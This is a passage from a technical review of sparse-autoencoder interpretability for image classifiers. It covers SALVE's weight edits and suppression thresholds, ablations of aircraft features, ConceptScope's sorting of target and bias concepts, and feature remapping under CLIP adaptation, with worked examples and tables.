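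Another way to test a description is to use it to make predictions. Chiaburu and colleagues had a language model describe a feature from captions of image patches and the activation at each patch. A language model then used the description to predict the activations in five other strongly activating images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Common measures of SAE quality, such as reconstruction error and sparsity, correlated neither with this score nor with one another, so a low reconstruction error is no reason to trust the descriptions. The test reveals little about moderate activations. It also sets negative values to zero, so SALVE's features would need a separate score for each sign.

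### Comparing features with human annotations

All these methods use correlations to evaluate a feature's name. Klotz and colleagues also checked whether a feature changes when the thing it supposedly stands for appears or disappears. They used CLIP and DINOv2 and trained four SAE designs with 128 to 4,096 features. The photographs came from COCO and CUB, a set of bird photographs with 312 annotated attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern.

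They first looked for the features that matched each annotation. They scored each match with F1, counting only whether a feature fired. An SAE may split one concept across several features, so they also allowed groups of features. If 50 photographs contain towers, and one feature fires only on the 30 church towers and another only on the 20 pump towers, their F1 scores are 0.75 and 0.57. A group that counts as active when either feature fires scores 1. To build a group, they picked the best feature, set aside the photographs it covered, and picked the next feature for the rest. They stopped at three features, or earlier if the score no longer improved. Larger SAEs find more matches by chance, so they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

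Next, they used an image generator to edit one attribute at a time. For birds, this produced 2,933 pairs of pictures, in which a plain breast might become spotted while the bird, its pose and the background stayed the same. For COCO, it produced 2,534 pairs in which one kind of object disappeared. Their measure, TAPAScore, is higher when features switch on as their attribute appears and off as it disappears. If an edit turns on the features for "spotted" in 40% of pairs and turns off those for "plain" in 30%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.7.

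Untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to zero on this test. The monosemanticity score, which Pach and colleagues had used to show that SAE features are purer than neurons, barely distinguished either from trained SAEs. That weakens their evidence somewhat, although they had checked the score against human judgements, and it was designed for single features, not for an average over a whole SAE.

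A better match with the annotations didn't always mean a better response to the edits. The table shows the results for CLIP on birds, with groups of up to three features:

| SAE design | Number of features with the best match | Response to edits as the SAE grows |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 512 | Follows the match closely |
| Matryoshka | 256 | Follows the match closely |
| TopK | 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply |
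| JumpReLU | 4,096 | Roughly stable |

A large TopK SAE can thus contain features that fire on photographs of a concept but respond to something other than the concept itself. On COCO, features in the largest SAEs also responded less to edits in three of the four designs. Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend SAEs of moderate size.

### Fine details are harder to name

The matches were clearly better for COCO's objects than for the birds' attributes. Some bird attributes still matched well. For cone-shaped bills, for example, the four strongest photographs were all correct. But the features matched to "orange upperparts" mostly found birds with orange underparts, so they captured the colour but not its location. For purple underparts, which are rare, none of the four strongest photographs was correct. When the researchers allowed groups of up to 20 features, half of the 312 attributes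 needed more than five.

Features matched to attributes that an edit should not have changed still switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for COCO. Faulty edits probably explain part of this, since reviewers rejected about 11% of 150 bird pairs in a blind recheck, although all of the pairs had passed the automatic filter.

But a poor match doesn't prove that a feature is meaningless. The annotations may be wrong, as some of the bird annotations were, and a feature can match only concepts on the list, as with Network Dissection. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) adds that matching such a list isn't the same as being understandable to people.

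For SALVE, these results give more reason to trust the labels "church" and "golf ball" than "surface texture" or "part of a golf club". The SAEs in the bird experiments received one vector per photograph, as Flovik's did, and such a vector may not preserve which part of an object has which property. The label "tower" is less certain than the first two but more certain than the last two. A tower is large and easy to see, but the feature could also respond to any tall, narrow shape, and the photographs Flovik shows fit either description.

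## Does the classifier depend on its class-defining features?

To find out whether a classifier needs a feature, researchers change the feature inside the network and see which predictions change. Removing any one of Sharma's aircraft features changed no predictions. But Flovik found that suppressing a class's dominant feature almost stopped the classifier from recognising that class.

### How SALVE edits the final weights

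The final layer has one weight wᵢⱼ for each class i and neuron j. Let cⱼ be the j-th number in the chosen feature's decoder column. SALVE replaces every weight with

w′ᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ × max(0, 1 ± α|cⱼ|)

The minus sign suppresses the feature, the plus sign enhances it, and α sets the strength. Neurons with a large |cⱼ| change the most. When the feature is suppressed, a neuron stops contributing once α|cⱼ| reaches 1.

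The factor after the multiplication sign depends on the neuron but not on the class. If we call it gⱼ, the edited logit of class i is

z′ᵢ = wᵢ₁(g₁x₁) + wᵢ₂(g₂x₂) + … + bᵢ

Editing the weights has the same effect as keeping the original weights and multiplying each neuron's activation by a fixed gain gⱼ. The edit therefore affects every feature that uses the rescaled neurons.

In the earlier example with three neurons, the church feature had the direction (2, 1, 0), and the church class had the weights (1, 2, −1). Suppressing the church feature with α = 0.25 gives the gains 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

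| Feature | Effect of one unit on the church logit, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Church | 4 | 2.5 |
| Tower | 1 | 0.5 |
| Petrol pump | −1 | −1.5 |

The edit reduces the church feature's effect by 37.5% but halves the tower feature's effect, because the tower feature supports the church class through the second neuron. For a church with a tower, the church logit falls from 9 to 5.5. Subtracting the church feature's two units from the activation vector would remove only that feature, leaving (4, 3, 1) − 2 × (2, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 1). The tower feature would then still add 1 to the church logit.

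The edit also ignores the signs in the decoder column. Features with the columns (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0) point in different directions, but SALVE would make the same edit for both. Even two perpendicular features can use the same neurons, so suppressing one can dampen the other.

### Churches without a church feature

Flovik tried the edit on the photograph of a church and a golf ball, which the classifier had labelled "church". Either suppressing the church feature or enhancing the golf ball feature changed the prediction to "golf ball". In both cases the Grad-CAM heat map moved from the church tower to the ball, but this adds little evidence because Grad-CAM shows what supports the predicted class, and that class had changed.

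On the Imagenette test photographs, suppressing the church feature reduced accuracy on churches to near zero and had little effect on the other nine classes. The same method worked for the other classes. Accuracy on golf balls was nearly perfect both before and after enhancing the golf ball feature, so this result mainly shows that the edit did no harm.

As α increased, accuracy on churches stayed level and then fell sharply, while the classifier spread its predictions for them over the other classes. We would expect a sharp fall from any steady reduction of the church logit, because a prediction changes only when another class's logit becomes higher than the church logit.

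Flovik repeated the experiment on the vision transformer. Suppressing its dominant church feature again brought accuracy on churches close to zero and largely spared the other classes. It is less clear whether accuracy on each of the transformer's other classes could also be suppressed to near zero, because the paper states that it could but also discusses curves that level off above zero. On CIFAR-100, moderate suppression of the aquarium fish feature lowered accuracy on that class with limited effects on the others, but stronger suppression affected them more.

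The edit could change more than one feature and still have small side effects. For example, if the gains shrink all the logits of a golf ball photograph by a similar proportion, the classifier still predicts "golf ball".

### Other ways to suppress a class

Flovik compared SALVE with two other methods, and both reduced accuracy on churches to near zero with minimal side effects. The first was adapted from ROME, a method for changing individual facts in language models. It takes the activation vector k of one church photograph and changes the final weights so that this photograph's church logit becomes about −10. For the church class, the new weights are

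w′ = w + ((−10 − w·k) / (k·k)) k

This is a rank-one update, meaning that the change to the weight matrix is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. The update changes the church logit of another photograph, with activation vector x, by (−10 − w·k)(k·x)/(k·k). If w·k is 12, the church logit falls by 19.8 for a photograph of a second church whose ratio (k·x)/(k·k) is 0.9, and by 6.6 for a photograph of a golf ball whose ratio is 0.3.

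The drop in the golf ball's church logit is harmless, since the classifier wasn't going to call it a church anyway. In ResNet-18, the numbers in x and k can't be negative because a ReLU comes before the averaging, so the edit can only lower the church logit or leave it unchanged. The other logits barely change. The side effects are therefore almost guaranteed to be small, though the method uses no SAE and only one photograph.

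The second method was activation steering, which adds a multiple of the feature's decoder column d to the activation vector whenever the classifier runs. To suppress a feature that is positive for churches, it replaces x with x − βd, where β sets the strength. The logit of class i then becomes

wᵢ·(x − βd) + bᵢ = wᵢ·x + (bᵢ − β wᵢ·d)

Steering makes the same change for every photograph, so in ResNet-18 steering this layer is the same as changing the ten constants in the final layer. Storing the new constants could make this steering permanent, although Flovik counts permanence as an advantage of SALVE's edits over steering.

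Changing a constant is a crude way to suppress a class. In *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) studied ways to make a classifier forget a class. They found that lowering the class's constant could greatly reduce accuracy on that class without changing how the network represents it. They also tested logit masking, which rules out the class after the network has computed its scores. The table shows average accuracy over five runs, each with one class masked.

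| Network and data set | Masked class, before and after | Other classes, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 75.6%, 0% | 84.8%, 86.8% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 38.0%, 0% | 59.7%, 59.8% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 76.5%, 0% | 73.9%, 77.8% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 27.0%, 0% | 48.1%, 48.2% |

Accuracy on the other classes rises because the network can no longer misclassify their photographs as the masked class. Masking thus works at least as well as SALVE's edit, without using any features. Near-zero accuracy on one class with few side effects is therefore weak evidence that the classifier depends on a particular feature. It also doesn't mean that the network has lost its information about churches, because SALVE's edit leaves the activation vectors unchanged, and one could train a new final layer to recognise churches from them.

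### The critical suppression threshold

Flovik also wanted to measure how much each class relies on its dominant feature. The critical suppression threshold, α_crit, is the smallest α at which a photograph's logit for its own class, without the constant bᵢ, reaches zero. Leaving out the index for the class, the edited logit is

z′(α) = w₁x₁ max(0, 1 − α|c₁|) + w₂x₂ max(0, 1 − α|c₂|) + …

As long as α|cⱼ| is below 1 for every neuron, the maximum has no effect and we can multiply out the brackets:

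z′(α) = z − αR

Here z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … is the original logit without its constant, and R = |c₁|w₁x₁ + |c₂|w₂x₂ + … measures how fast suppression lowers it. Setting z′(α) to zero gives

α_crit ≈ z/R

For example, let w = (2, 1, −0.5), x = (1, 1, 1) and |c| = (0.5, 0.2, 0.1). Then z = 2.5 and R = 1 + 0.2 − 0.05 = 1.15, so the estimate is 2.17. But the first neuron stops contributing at α = 2, which is below the estimate.

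| α | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Exact logit | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.45 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3.33 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0 | −1.33 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −3.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −9 |

Between α = 2 and α = 5, the exact logit is (1 − 0.2α) − 0.5(1 − 0.1α) = 0.5 − 0.15α, which reaches zero at α ≈ 3.33. The linear estimate reaches zero too early because it keeps counting a decrease from the first neuron after that neuron has stopped contributing.

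Flovik describes the estimate as a lower bound, which is correct here. In general, it is a lower bound only if the neurons that have stopped contributing supported the class on balance, with each neuron weighted by how far α|cⱼ| exceeds 1. If they mostly opposed the class, the estimate can be too high. Suppose three neurons contribute 2, −1 and −0.2, and their |cⱼ| values are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1. The estimate is 0.8/0.08 = 10, but the exact threshold is about 3.1 because the neuron contributing −1 stops contributing at α = 2.

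For ResNet-18, the linear estimate was reasonable because most neurons were still contributing at the exact threshold. For the vision transformer, the estimate was far too low because the threshold was often so high that many neurons had already stopped contributing. Flovik suggests that the transformer's curved representation space may be responsible, but curvature in earlier layers can't cause this error directly because both formulas start from the same final activation vector.

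A prediction can also change well before α_crit. If another class has a logit of 1 in the worked example and the edit doesn't change it, the prediction switches to that class at α = 1.30. Flovik therefore also measured the edit strength at which accuracy on a class falls to 50%. This agreed well with the exact thresholds in ResNet-18, but the two were further apart in the vision transformer. Less confident predictions might explain this, since the other classes' logits then start closer to the highest one.

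The exact calculation leaves out photographs whose logit never crosses from positive to negative. Some of these may be the hardest to suppress, so the reported thresholds could make a class look more fragile than it is.

### Why thresholds are hard to compare between classes

The thresholds differ between classes, and Flovik takes this to mean that some classes rely on their dominant feature more than others. But α_crit also depends on the length of the feature's decoder column, which SALVE doesn't fix. Doubling the column's length doubles every |cⱼ| and halves the threshold, even if the feature's activations halve to compensate. In the worked example, the exact threshold would fall from 3.33 to 1.67 and the estimate from 2.17 to 1.09.

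Two classes could therefore have different thresholds simply because their features' columns differ in length. Multiplying each threshold by the length of its column would correct for this. For example, a threshold of 3 with a column of length 1 and a threshold of 1.5 with a column of length 2 both become 3. Comparisons between photographs are safer for the same feature and class, because the column doesn't change.

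Ten SAEs that Flovik trained from different seeds had nearly identical suppression curves, which suggests that a given class gets a similar column length each time, though the lengths could still differ between classes. Similar behaviour across seeds does not seem to be a general rule. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) found that the effect of removing a feature carried over for only 12% to 70% of matched pairs in other vision models.

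The batch size used to train the classifier also affected the thresholds. With batches of 8 to 16 photographs, moderate suppression could bring every class close to zero. With batches of 64 to 128, many thresholds were higher and only some classes could be fully suppressed. Flovik suggests that large batches lead to more entangled features. This is plausible, but the classifiers may also differ in the scale of their activations and therefore in the lengths of the columns.

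In a few of these experiments, accuracy on a class fell and then partly recovered as α increased. The formula alone can produce this pattern. In the table above, the logit falls to −0.25 at α = 5 and returns to zero at α = 10, because the neuron that lowers the logit is the last to stop contributing.

### Controls that are missing

Flovik doesn't report what happens if the edit uses a random direction or a class's average activation vector instead of an SAE feature.

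A random direction would probably do little damage. If every |cⱼ| were the same, all neurons would have the same gain, every weighted sum would shrink in proportion, and the ranking of the classes would hardly change. The numbers in a random column vary, but their variation is unrelated to any class, so their effects should mostly cancel over 512 neurons. If SALVE's church feature did much more damage than a random direction, we could conclude that its column picks out neurons that matter especially for churches.

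An edit based on the class average would be a stricter control. In a collapsed network, the average church vector (after subtracting the average of all classes) points in the same direction as the church class's final weights. The church feature's column probably points in a similar direction. This edit might therefore work just as well, in which case the SAE would have added nothing to this experiment. The ROME-style edit is already close to this control, because one church photograph's activation vector should resemble the class average.

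Hatami and colleagues provide further evidence that class averages are enough. Their method takes the average activation vector of the class to be forgotten and subtracts the part that a combination of the other classes' averages can reproduce. It then makes the next layer less sensitive to the remaining direction. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, while accuracy on the other classes rose from 84.8% to 86.2%. The comparison with SALVE is indirect because this method edits five stages of the network, whereas SALVE edits only the final layer.

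Random controls have performed surprisingly well in language models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a test that transfers features from one word to another. For example, moving some features from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model put Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. A normally trained SAE scored 0.72. An SAE whose decoder columns had to stay close to their random starting directions scored 0.73, and one whose columns stayed fixed scored between 0.57 and 0.62.

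The 0.73 is less damaging than it looks. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a column that meets this threshold can still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with almost any direction it needs to learn. But the completely random columns also did fairly well, perhaps because the test learns which of about 74,000 features to transfer and so has many to choose from. Flovik edits a single feature chosen from its class averages, which gives a random direction much less chance of success, though only an experiment can establish how much less.

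### Aircraft features that change no prediction

Sharma's classifier is ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network that identified the aircraft family correctly in 92.2% of test photographs. The SAE has 8,192 features and processes the network's final maps at each of 49 positions, before the network averages them. Sharma set one feature's activation to zero, decoded the result and ran the rest of the classifier on it. Sharma measured the drops in the logit relative to its value with the SAE's ordinary reconstruction, so the reconstruction error doesn't count as an effect of the feature.

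The table shows averages over the eight features selected for the study, each tested on its 50 strongest patches.

| Change | Drop in the correct class's logit | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the feature at its strongest position | 0.007 | 0% |
| Remove the feature at all 49 positions | 0.098 | 0% |
| Remove a random feature at all 49 positions | 0.000 | 0% |
| Blur the feature's strongest patch | 0.478 | 1.5% |
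| Blur that patch and its neighbours | 4.503 | 22% |
| Blur a random patch and its neighbours | 1.074 | 4.5% |

The three class-specific features, whose strongest patches all came from one aircraft family, had somewhat larger effects than the other five, but each still had little influence on its own. Removing one of them everywhere lowered the logit by 0.154 on average, compared with 0.065 for the others. The largest drop was 0.237, for the Boeing 747 feature.

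The random-feature control is weak because most of the 8,192 features are presumably inactive on any given photograph, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. A better control would remove a vector of the same length in a random direction. Blurring isn't a fair comparison either, because it disturbs every feature that responds to the blurred part of the photograph. It shows that the region matters, but not that the selected feature is the reason.

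The photographs may also have been too easy for one feature to make a difference. Removing a feature everywhere lowered the correct class's logit by 0.098 on average, but its probability by less than 0.001. The same fall in the logit would have lowered a probability near 0.5 by over 0.02, so the classifier must have been almost certain about most of these photographs. Harder photographs would have been a better test of whether a single feature can ever be decisive.

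### Clear features are not always useful ones

The eight aircraft features were a small set chosen by hand. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) scored the interpretability and steerability of all 65,536 features of an SAE trained on CLIP. They measured interpretability with an automatic method that finds the best name for each feature and scores how well that name fits. To measure steerability, they set each feature to a high value while a vision-language model, LLaVA, processed a blank white image, and asked the model to describe the image in one word. The steerability score measures how close that word is in meaning to the feature's name. Increasing a feature named "dishwasher" produced "dishwasher", but increasing one named "file cabinet" produced "fax".

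| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low interpretability | 36.26% | 25.03% |
| High interpretability | 19.87% | 18.84% |

About 81% of the features were low on at least one of the two scores, where "low" means below the average of all the features. If half the features were above average on each score and the two scores were unrelated, 75% would be low on at least one, so the result doesn't show that four fifths of the features are useless.

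Of the features with high interpretability, 49% also had high steerability, compared with 41% of those with low interpretability. A fitting name is therefore only weak evidence that increasing a feature will produce the named concept. Kulkarni and colleagues got similar proportions with a different image network and language model.

This experiment doesn't directly test whether a classifier depends on its features. It increases a feature on a blank image, which shows what the feature can cause. Removing the feature from a photograph would test whether the network's output depends on it there. LLaVA also produces words, while a classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes. But the weak relation between the scores is a good reason not to treat SALVE's convincing pictures of the church feature as evidence that the classifier uses it.

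### Why the church feature and the aircraft features behave differently

Part of the difference comes from the size of the change. Sharma removed exactly what each feature added, whereas Flovik increased α until accuracy collapsed, which also dampened other features on the same neurons. The most comparable experiment would set the church feature's entry to zero and change nothing else. Flovik's steering method does this when β equals the feature's entry for the photograph. Someone with the data could check whether accuracy falls by that strength or only beyond it.

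Another difference is that SALVE's SAE receives a single averaged vector, so one feature can account for much of what the final layer uses. The aircraft SAE works before the averaging, where each position supplies only 1/49 of the average. Removing one of its features at every position had about 14 times the effect of removing it only at its strongest position, so a feature's influence is spread over much of the picture. Even removing it everywhere had a small effect, however, so the averaging can't be the whole explanation.

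The task probably matters more. Imagenette has ten very different classes, and one feature can represent most of what separates churches from golf balls. The 70 aircraft families share wings, windows and landing gear, so the classifier has to combine many small differences. Suppose the correct class scores 6 higher than the next class. If a single feature supplies that whole lead, removing it leaves a tie, but if twelve features supply 0.5 each, removing one still leaves a lead of 5.5.

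A large SAE can also divide evidence that a small one would keep together, much as SALVE's SAE did when its sparsity penalty was too low. SALVE used the same kind of classifier and the same ten classes, so a weak effect here may arise because the SAE divided the evidence, not because the classifier spreads it widely.

Single features can still matter when the SAE is large and the task is detailed. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 24,576 features on layer 11 of a CLIP network and used it with a bird classifier. When they reduced a "blue feathers" feature in a photograph of a blue jay, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back, so the new prediction came from the change to the feature rather than from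 imperfect reconstruction.

A single feature can be decisive here because blue feathers are a large part of the difference between these two birds. Stevens and colleagues also suppressed a "sand" feature in a network that labels each part of a picture. The network then labeled the sandy areas "earth, ground" and "water", and the labels elsewhere hardly changed. The researchers found these examples by exploring the features, so the examples show that single features can matter but not how often they do.

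*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger comparison from language models, using features that respond to only one word and its variants. Removing such features lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer. In late layers, the removal changed the output directly, while in early layers it disrupted the layers that followed. By analogy, features next to a classifier's final layer should have a direct effect, as SALVE's do.

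The aircraft features were also close to the output but still had little effect, so depth alone doesn't explain the difference. Cho and colleagues found that the choice of SAE mattered too, even with the same language model. With some SAEs, removing a feature had a lasting effect on the word's score. With another family of SAEs, the word returned to no worse than twice its earlier rank among the model's predictions in 96% to 98% of cases. The researchers' best remaining explanation was how the SAEs were trained. Separating the classifier's influence from the autoencoder's in the image experiments would require training SALVE's kind of SAE on the aircraft classifier, or Sharma's kind on the Imagenette classifier, and removing features in the same way from both.

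## What do shared features show about how classes are related?

A class-defining feature helps separate one class from the others, so it shows little about what the classes have in common. Shared features can show more, but a feature that appears in two classes doesn't necessarily affect the classifier's predictions for both.

### The tower experiment

The tower feature, one of the weaker features in the ResNet-18, responds to both churches and tower-like petrol pumps. Flovik suppressed and enhanced it with SALVE's usual edit, which rescales the neurons in the feature's decoder column.

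Suppressing the feature reduced accuracy on petrol pumps and left accuracy on churches almost unchanged. Enhancing it increased accuracy on petrol pumps. Accuracy on chain saws, which have no obvious connection with towers, rose slightly when Flovik suppressed the feature and fell slightly when Flovik enhanced it. The discussion includes no percentages for these changes. The church feature was checked with ten SAE seeds, but the discussion includes no mention of a similar check for this feature.

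Flovik concludes that the classifier relies on the tower feature to recognise some older, column-shaped pumps. In Flovik's account, the church class is more robust because it has a richer set of redundant features, such as stained glass and steeples. Flovik suggests that the network learned a spurious negative correlation between towers and chain saws, so the tower feature inhibits the chain saw class.

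### Redundant features or a large lead?

The result for pumps is the most convincing, because the top photographs suggested it before the edit confirmed it. The explanation for churches is weaker. A steeple is a kind of tower, so it would probably activate the tower feature instead of replacing it. Suppressing the dominant church feature also reduced accuracy on churches to near zero. If stained glass and other details were enough to identify a church, we would expect the network to still recognize some churches after that edit. The edit may have weakened those details as well, or the church feature may already combine most of them, in which case churches have one strong feature rather than many redundant ones.

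Accuracy also depends on how far ahead the correct class is. Suppose an edit lowers the church and petrol pump logits by 2 and leaves the chain saw logit unchanged. These three invented photographs show what could happen:

| Photograph | Church logit | Petrol pump logit | Chain saw logit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church with a tower | 12 → 10 | 3 → 1 | 2 → 2 | Church → church |
| Column-shaped pump | 4 → 2 | 7 → 5 | 6 → 6 | Petrol pump → chain saw |
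| Chain saw | 1 → −1 | 6 → 4 | 5 → 5 | Petrol pump → chain saw |

As in Flovik's experiment, the church is still classified correctly, the pump is now misclassified, and the chain saw is now classified correctly. But here the edit affects churches and pumps equally and doesn't act on the chain saw logit. The church stays correct because its logit started far ahead, and the chain saw becomes correct because the logit of its closest competing class fell.

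If this explanation is right, photographs should move between the petrol pump and chain saw classes. To test this, one could count how many of the misclassified pumps were labelled as chain saws, and how many of the newly correct chain saws were previously labelled as pumps. Measuring the logits directly would be a better test.

### Does a tower count against a chain saw?

SALVE's formula largely guarantees that suppression and enhancement have opposite effects, which Flovik treats as a consistent pattern. As long as no neuron has reached zero, suppression changes a logit from z to z − αR and enhancement changes it to z + αR, so any class whose logit rises under one edit must fall under the other. The two results for chain saws are therefore closer to one observation than to two.

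The edit could also affect a chain saw photograph that contains no tower feature. In the earlier three-neuron example, the tower's decoder column was (0, 1, 1) and its encoder row was (−0.4, 0.8, 0.2). Suppose a chain saw photograph has the activation vector (3, 1, 2), and the chain saw class has the weights (2, −1, −1). The tower's entry for this photograph is then −1.2 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.

| Edit, with α = 0.5 | Gains of the three neurons | Chain saw logit |
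|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 6 − 1 − 2 = 3 |
| Suppress the tower feature | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 6 − 0.5 − 1 = 4.5 |
| Enhance the tower feature | 1, 1.5, 1.5 | 6 − 1.5 − 3 = 1.5 |

The change in the chain saw logit comes from two neurons that the tower feature happens to share with other things. The logit rises and falls as if a tower inhibited the chain saw class, but the photograph has no tower for the edit to remove.

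Features for different concepts can also be active on the same input. Hindupur and colleagues trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Imagenette photographs. All of them separated the classes well, but features for different concepts still tended to occur together. Something in chain saw photographs might, for example, also activate the tower feature.

Two calculations using only the trained networks and the photographs would help separate these explanations. The first is the dot product of the tower feature's decoder column with each class's final weights, which gives the feature's direct effect on each logit. If the tower feature inhibits chain saws, this number should be negative for the chain saw class, assuming the feature's entry is positive. The second subtracts only the tower feature's own contribution from each activation vector. Photographs with a tower entry of zero would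 be unchanged, so any remaining effect on chain saws would have to come from the feature.

Even a negative effect isn't necessarily spurious. Few people photograph chain saws in front of towers, so a tower is reasonable evidence that a picture shows something else. The link would be harmful if the classifier failed to recognise a chain saw just because a tower stood behind it. Pasting towers into the backgrounds of chain saw photographs would test for that.

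### Target, context and bias

Classes can share a background as well as a part, such as a church's tower. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) reports that about 75% of ImageNet's photographs of leatherback sea turtles show a beach and only 15% were taken under water. A classifier trained on these photographs might learn to treat sand as evidence for a turtle and then miss one that is swimming.

ConceptScope looks for such patterns by giving each SAE feature one of three roles in each class:

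- A target concept is something essential for recognising the class, such as a turtle's shell or head.
- A context concept appears with the class but isn't needed to recognise it, such as the sea.
- A bias concept is a context concept that appears with the class disproportionately often, such as the beach.

The SAE has 32,768 features and processes patches from a CLIP network. Choi and Lim dropped features that never responded strongly and features that responded to too many photographs, which left 3,103. To decide whether a feature is a target, they hide the parts of a photograph where it is active and see whether the rest still matches the class name. They also try the reverse, keeping only those parts. Let s be the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for the picture and its vector for the class name. The two scores are

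necessity = average of s(whole photograph) / s(photograph without the concept)

sufficiency = average of s(concept alone) / s(whole photograph)

and the alignment score is the average of the two. For a photograph of a freight car, the similarity was 0.25. It fell to 0.20 when they hid the regions for "freight train" and rose to 0.27 when they kept only those regions. The necessity is 0.25/0.20 = 1.25, the sufficiency is 0.27/0.25 = 1.08, and the alignment score is about 1.17. Hiding the railway tracks hardly changed the similarity, and keeping only the tracks lowered it, so the tracks counted as context.

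Choi and Lim calculate these scores from 128 photographs per class, for the 20 features that are strongest in that class. A feature is a target if its alignment score is at least

class mean + α × standard deviation

They chose α by checking which value best separated the scores into two clusters. The best value on average across six data sets was 0, which makes the class mean the threshold, although 1 was slightly better for ImageNet. A context feature then counts as a bias if its average activation in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for all context features. In the data sets without known biases, this gave an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class.

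That average doesn't show that these data sets are badly biased, because the threshold is relative. In any class where a few backgrounds are much more common than the rest, the most common ones will usually pass the threshold. The rule also doesn't compare the class with other classes, so a background that is equally common everywhere could count as a bias in all of them. Choi and Lim's filter removes only the most widespread features.

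The roles are still useful because the same feature can have different roles in different classes. ImageNet also has a seashore class, where the beach feature would presumably be a target. Label entropy would show that the feature is spread over several classes, but not that sand is essential to one of them and incidental to another.

### How well does the sorting work?

Choi and Lim first checked whether SAE features reliably detect concepts. On six data sets with human labels, the best feature for each concept averaged an F1 of 0.72. Captions from two vision-language models did worse, at 0.58 and 0.43. The features were better at detecting objects (0.83) than textures (0.57) or emotions (0.55), so the sorting is probably less reliable for subtle concepts.

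They also used data sets in which each class has a known bias, such as birds that usually appear over water or land. For each bias, they retrieved the ten test photographs that most activated the matching features and counted how many contained the biased attribute. ConceptScope scored 100% on two of the data sets, but so did two earlier methods. On a third, NICO++, ConceptScope scored between 72.9% and 74.0% at three levels of bias, while the best earlier method scored between 60.0% and 66.7%.

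CLIP's own biases might distort the alignment scores. To test this, Choi and Lim cut the albatrosses out of 100 photographs and pasted them onto ocean and forest backgrounds. The similarity with the word "albatross" was 0.281 over the ocean and 0.252 over the forest, so CLIP is biased towards the ocean. But the seabird feature had alignment scores of 1.05 and 1.15 on the two backgrounds, while the ocean and forest features stayed between 0.83 and 0.88. The bias was too small for either background to be classed as a target. They tested only one class this way, but the sorting also agreed closely when they used three CLIP models trained on different data.

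A further experiment comes closer to testing what classifiers use. Choi and Lim divided the test photographs of each ImageNet class into four groups, according to whether the target and bias concepts were stronger or weaker than in the average training photograph. They then measured the accuracy of 34 classifiers on each group:

| Target concept | Bias concept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | Highest |
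| Strong | Weak | Second |
| Weak | Strong | Third |
| Weak | Weak | Lowest |

The target concept is strong in the first two groups, so the lower accuracy in the second group is consistent with the classifiers partly relying on the usual background. But photographs with an unusual background may be harder for other reasons. For instance, a swimming turtle may be partly hidden or seen from an unfamiliar angle. Changing the background of the same photograph would avoid this problem.

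### New classes from existing features

Shared features can also help a model learn new classes, because the model may already have the features it needs. Lim and colleagues tested this in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* using PatchSAE, the 49,152-feature SAE they trained on CLIP's patches.

They first replaced the activations in layer 11 with the SAE's reconstruction. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.25% to 64.82% with all the features in use, and to 0.1% with none, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. When they kept only the features that fired most often for a photograph's class, accuracy rose with the number kept. Removing the features that fired most often across the whole data set had little effect at first.

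The last result makes sense, because a feature that is active for every class can't help distinguish between them. A feature that several classes share is more useful because it can narrow the choice. However, the experiment exaggerates the value of the class features. Applying the right mask to a test photograph requires knowing its class, so the mask itself reveals part of the answer.

Lim and colleagues then compared CLIP with a version adapted by a method called MaPLe. MaPLe keeps CLIP's existing weights and adds a few trainable vectors to the inputs of the early layers in both the image network and the text network. For each of 11 data sets, they used a version of MaPLe trained on half of the classes, with a few photographs from each.

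They ran both versions through the same SAE and compared the features that were most active for each class. A feature could be highly active in both versions, only before adaptation, or only after. The table shows the average number of features of each kind per class for four of the data sets, using the classes that MaPLe was trained on.

| Data set | Active in both | Only before | Only after | Accuracy before and after |
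|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 69.88%, 73.80% |
| Flowers102 (flowers) | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.32%, 88.07% |
| DTD (textures) | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.12%, 75.17% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.61%, 73.07% |

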